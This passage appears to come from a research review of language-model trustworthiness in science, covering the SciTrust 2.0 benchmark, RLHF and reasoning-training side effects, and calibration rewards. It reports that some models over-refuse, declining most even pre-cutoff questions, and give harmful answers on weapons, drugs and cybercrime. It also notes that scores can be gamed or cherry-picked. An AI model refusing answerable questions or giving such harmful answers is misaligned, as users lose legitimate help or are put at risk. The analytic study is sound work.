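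Automated checking can direct experts to the claims that most need review. In *DeepFact*, experts assessed all 621 test claims once, then reviewed only those where a checker disagreed with the current verdict, which were 361 claims, then 247, then 182. Huang and colleagues calculated that reviewing three quarters of these disagreements would have been almost as effective as reviewing them all, with final accuracy on the hidden claims of 89.5% rather than 90.9%, but that accuracy would have been only 76.2% if experts had reviewed a quarter.

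### Output grows faster than people can check it

Mathematicians face a similar limit, because Lean can check millions of lines of proof but specialists still have to read the definitions. Hales reports that an AI system at Anthropic generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By comparison, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, because they think poor work could do lasting damage.

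In other sciences, people have to check much more of the output. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. If that is right, 134 hours of checking per run is worthwhile. But a laboratory could start a new run every day, and it would then need more than 20 people working 40-hour weeks to check the results. It should therefore start only as many runs as it has time to check.

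## Several properties measured in the same models

Most studies of language models in science measure only one or two properties at a time, so they rarely show whether a model that does well on one property also does well on others, or whether training for one harms another. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tested seven models, four of them specialised for science, on truthfulness, robustness, safety and ethics.

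### Questions and answers written by GPT-4o

The benchmark combines existing tests with about 500 new open-ended questions in each of chemistry, computer science, physics and biology. GPT-4o wrote each question and a reference answer from a review article, criticised and rewrote the pair, then revised the answer again. Ten scientists rated small samples from each stage and gave the final versions the highest marks.

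GPT-4o also scored the models' answers. Other metrics measured how closely an answer's words or meaning matched the reference answer, and their results often conflicted with GPT-4o's scores. In chemistry, GPT-4o gave o4-mini 0.95 out of 1 and the science model FORGE-L 0.49, but FORGE-L's answers shared more words with the reference answers.

The judge's score is probably more useful, since a good answer can use different words from the reference answer. But if GPT-4o gets a fact wrong, it can put the error in a reference answer and then mark down a model that contradicts it. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as o4-mini, the model it rated highest, but o4-mini also did best on most of the multiple-choice tests, which GPT-4o did not mark.

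### Results by dimension

The first three columns of results below are averages over the four fields. The "harmful" column covers requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

| Model | Type | Judge's score | Hallucination: self-check | Hallucination: reference check | Harmful answers | Ethics questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 0.94 | 7% | 36% | 0% | 99% |
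| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | General | 0.79 | 19% | 83% | 4% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 0.62 | 41% | 55% | 14% | 99% |
| FORGE-L | Science | 0.48 | 43% | 83% | 70% | 48% |
| SciGLM-6B | Science | 0.34 | 47% | 73% | 92% | 83% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | Science | 0.33 | 45% | 69% | 14% | 58% |
| Galactica-120B | Science | 0.29 | 53% | 71% | 56% | 49% |

Herron and colleagues conclude, mostly correctly, that the general models did better overall on every dimension. But Llama 4 Scout and Claude gave harmful answers to 53% and 41% of requests about cybercrime, more than any of the science models did. In the robustness tests, which added typing errors or changed words, Llama 4 Scout lost much of its accuracy and FORGE-L lost little. However, in one of these tests FORGE-L had answered only 15% of the original questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall far.

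Among the science models, a good score on one property did not reliably mean good scores on the others. FORGE-L had the best score from the judge but the worst on ethics, where random guessing would score about 50%. SciGLM did best on ethics but gave the most harmful answers about weapons and drugs.

Another safety test counts knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security as a risk. By this measure o4-mini was the least safe model, although it gave no harmful answers about weapons or drugs. FORGE-L looked very safe because it got only 12% of the biology questions right, which is worse than random guessing.

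The two hallucination checks measure different things. In the self-check, a model answers the same question several times and its answers are checked for contradictions, so this really measures consistency. In the reference check, a model called Lynx compares an answer with GPT-4o's reference. Claude came second on the self-check and last on the reference check. One possible reason is that Lynx counted correct details in Claude's answers as unsupported because the reference lacked them.

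Some scores also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Llama 4 Scout got 31% on the science test SciQ, but 97% after seeing two worked examples. Two examples can't teach a model that much science, so without them it had probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

### Why the general models did better

Size alone doesn't explain the gap. Galactica has 120 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion, of which it uses only 17 billion for each token.

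Age and training are more likely explanations. The general models all date from 2025, whereas Galactica came out in 2022 and FORGE in 2023. FORGE-L was trained on 257 billion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, roughly 150 times as many. Developers had also trained the general models much more extensively to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Researchers could test whether specialisation itself helps or harms by training a general model further on scientific papers and comparing its results before and after. Darwin1.5 would have suited this comparison because its developers built it from LLaMA-7B, but Herron and colleagues did not test LLaMA-7B. *SciTrust* (2024), an earlier version of the benchmark, also found that a general model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, did well alongside four science models, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation either.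 The results are a good reason to avoid these four science models, but not scientific training in general.

### Which of the seven properties the benchmark covers

SciTrust 2.0 measures hallucination directly and consistency indirectly, through the self-check and the reworded questions. It doesn't test attribution, verification, uncertainty identification, contextualisation or time sensitivity.

Its question-writing method even works against contextualisation. The instructions told GPT-4o to turn a paper's findings into broader principles and to leave specific experimental set-ups out of the answer. A model that stated who took part in a study and for how long would therefore match the reference answer less well.

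No published benchmark appears to test contextualisation and time sensitivity together with the other five properties. Some cover time sensitivity and one other property. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) tests whether models stay consistent when a question refers to time in different ways, and all the models tested did poorly. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) checks for hallucinations in both a model's answer and the dates it gives in support. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* argues that general safety benchmarks suit science poorly, but it proposes a framework and does not measure any models.

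### Side effects of training on human preferences

To see what a training method does, researchers need to test the same model before and after training, because comparing different models can't show this. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer.

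On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, leaks of private information rose by 12%, and toxic language barely changed. Most of the loss in truthfulness came from the first stage of training, in which the models learned to copy preferred answers, rather than from the later training on comparisons.

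The ethics and stereotype results may have the same cause. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether an action was immoral, and the right answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, saying yes meant agreeing with a stereotype. A model that had become more likely to say yes to any question would improve on the first test and get worse on the second.

### Accuracy, calibration and consistency after reasoning training

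Later studies examined the training that teaches models to reason step by step. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest available versions. They measured accuracy on general knowledge questions, and they measured calibration using answer agreement as the confidence score.

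| Model | Training | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% → 70.8% | 0.146 → 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 54.5% → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuning only | 64.3% → 58.6% | 0.112 → 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuning only | 60.6% → 62.3% | 0.110 → 0.183 |

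Accuracy and calibration moved together in the first three models, but Qwen3-14B became slightly more accurate and much less well calibrated. The table can't establish which stage of training was responsible, because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and methods (*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, 2026).

Yao and colleagues also report that some reasoning models lose internal information about their own uncertainty. That result looks unreliable because nearly all the accuracy figures for the tool that reads this information are identical to the models' scores on TriviaQA.

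The effect of training can also depend on the subject. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), reinforcement learning raised DAPO-32B's accuracy in mathematics from 43.0% to 61.3% and made its repeated answers much more alike, lowering their entropy from 1.61 to 0.61. But Yao and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model fell from 64.1% to 58.5% accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

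Models that answer more consistently may also be worse calibrated. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models became more overconfident as training made their outputs less varied. Adding a reward for variety reduced the problem.

### Changing only the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on 20,000 questions, two thirds of which lacked at least one passage needed for the answer. Ordinary training gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The new method also had the model state its confidence, q, and used this reward:

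reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if given with 90% confidence and 0.01 points if given with 10% confidence.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

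| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. The ordinary model's calibration errors are the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

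The new method also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. Without the analysis, the new method's calibration error on the training task was still only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

The researchers also tested whether the model's confidence scores were consistent with one another. If only one answer can be right, the confidence a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on the training task but often higher on new tasks, though less so than with ordinary training.

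Improving calibration can reduce accuracy. In a version for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration on new tasks, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods for improving calibration made Qwen3-8B less accurate.

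### Abstention on questions after the cutoff

None of these training studies measured time sensitivity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It asked models about news from August to December 2025, which was after all their cutoffs, so they should usually have declined to answer.

Ordinary chat models declined 25% of the questions about 2025, compared with 17% for models given reinforcement learning and 8% for models that had learned to reason from a stronger model. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning declined 77%, but they also declined 74% of the questions about 2023, which was before their cutoffs, so they had become reluctant to answer in general. A test that used only the 2025 questions would have made them look the most aware of what they didn't know.

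### Why a correlation does not predict the effect of a remedy

If models with good attribution also tend to be consistent, it is tempting to expect that a remedy for one will improve the other. These invented scores show why it may not:

| Model | Attribution before | Consistency before | Attribution after | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Medium | 60 | 70 | 75 | 66 |
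| Large | 80 | 90 | 90 | 87 |

Attribution and consistency are perfectly correlated across the models, both before and after the remedy, because larger models are better at both. But the remedy improved attribution and reduced consistency in every model. The correlation doesn't reflect this effect because it comes from differences in model size, and the remedy doesn't make a model larger.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured correlations of this kind across 26 chat models. They combined 12 standard tests into a general capability score, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the misconceptions test that Li and colleagues used. More capable models were usually more truthful by this measure, but RLHF made the four small models less truthful. Correlations like this one therefore can't test the predictions in Pantha and colleagues' table of remedies.

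### One trust score or a profile

A single trust score is convenient for scientists choosing a model and for leaderboards ranking them. Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, and Damani and colleagues show that a well-designed combined reward can improve calibration without losing much accuracy. A combined score can also expose a model that does well on one measure by neglecting another. In *TruthRL* (2025), one version of a model had an extremely low hallucination rate but gave so few meaningful answers that its overall truthfulness score was negative.

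The argument for reporting separate scores is that a combined score can hide which property changed. The Brier score, for example, reflects both calibration and accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy across language models was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration. A developer could therefore improve a model's Brier score by making the model more accurate, then present the result as better calibration.

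The models' ranking can also depend on which scores are averaged. In the SciTrust 2.0 results, SciGLM beats FORGE-L by 59 to 48 if we average the judge's score and the ethics score. Adding the share of weapons and drugs requests that did not produce a harmful answer to the average puts FORGE-L slightly ahead, by 42.2 to 41.7.

Different users also need to weight the properties differently. Suppose system A scores 95 for attribution and 40 for time sensitivity, while system B scores 70 and 65. Both average 67.5, but a doctor asking about velorastat should prefer B, because A is more likely to give the outdated 9 mmHg while correctly citing the 2021 paper. A historian tracing who first reported the result might prefer A.

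It is therefore better to publish a profile than an average, since readers can calculate their own weighted score from a profile but can't recover the separate scores from an average. Users can also set minimum scores for each property, so that good attribution can't make up for dangerously outdated answers. The main risk is that developers will advertise only their best results, so evaluators should fix the list of properties before testing and publish every score.
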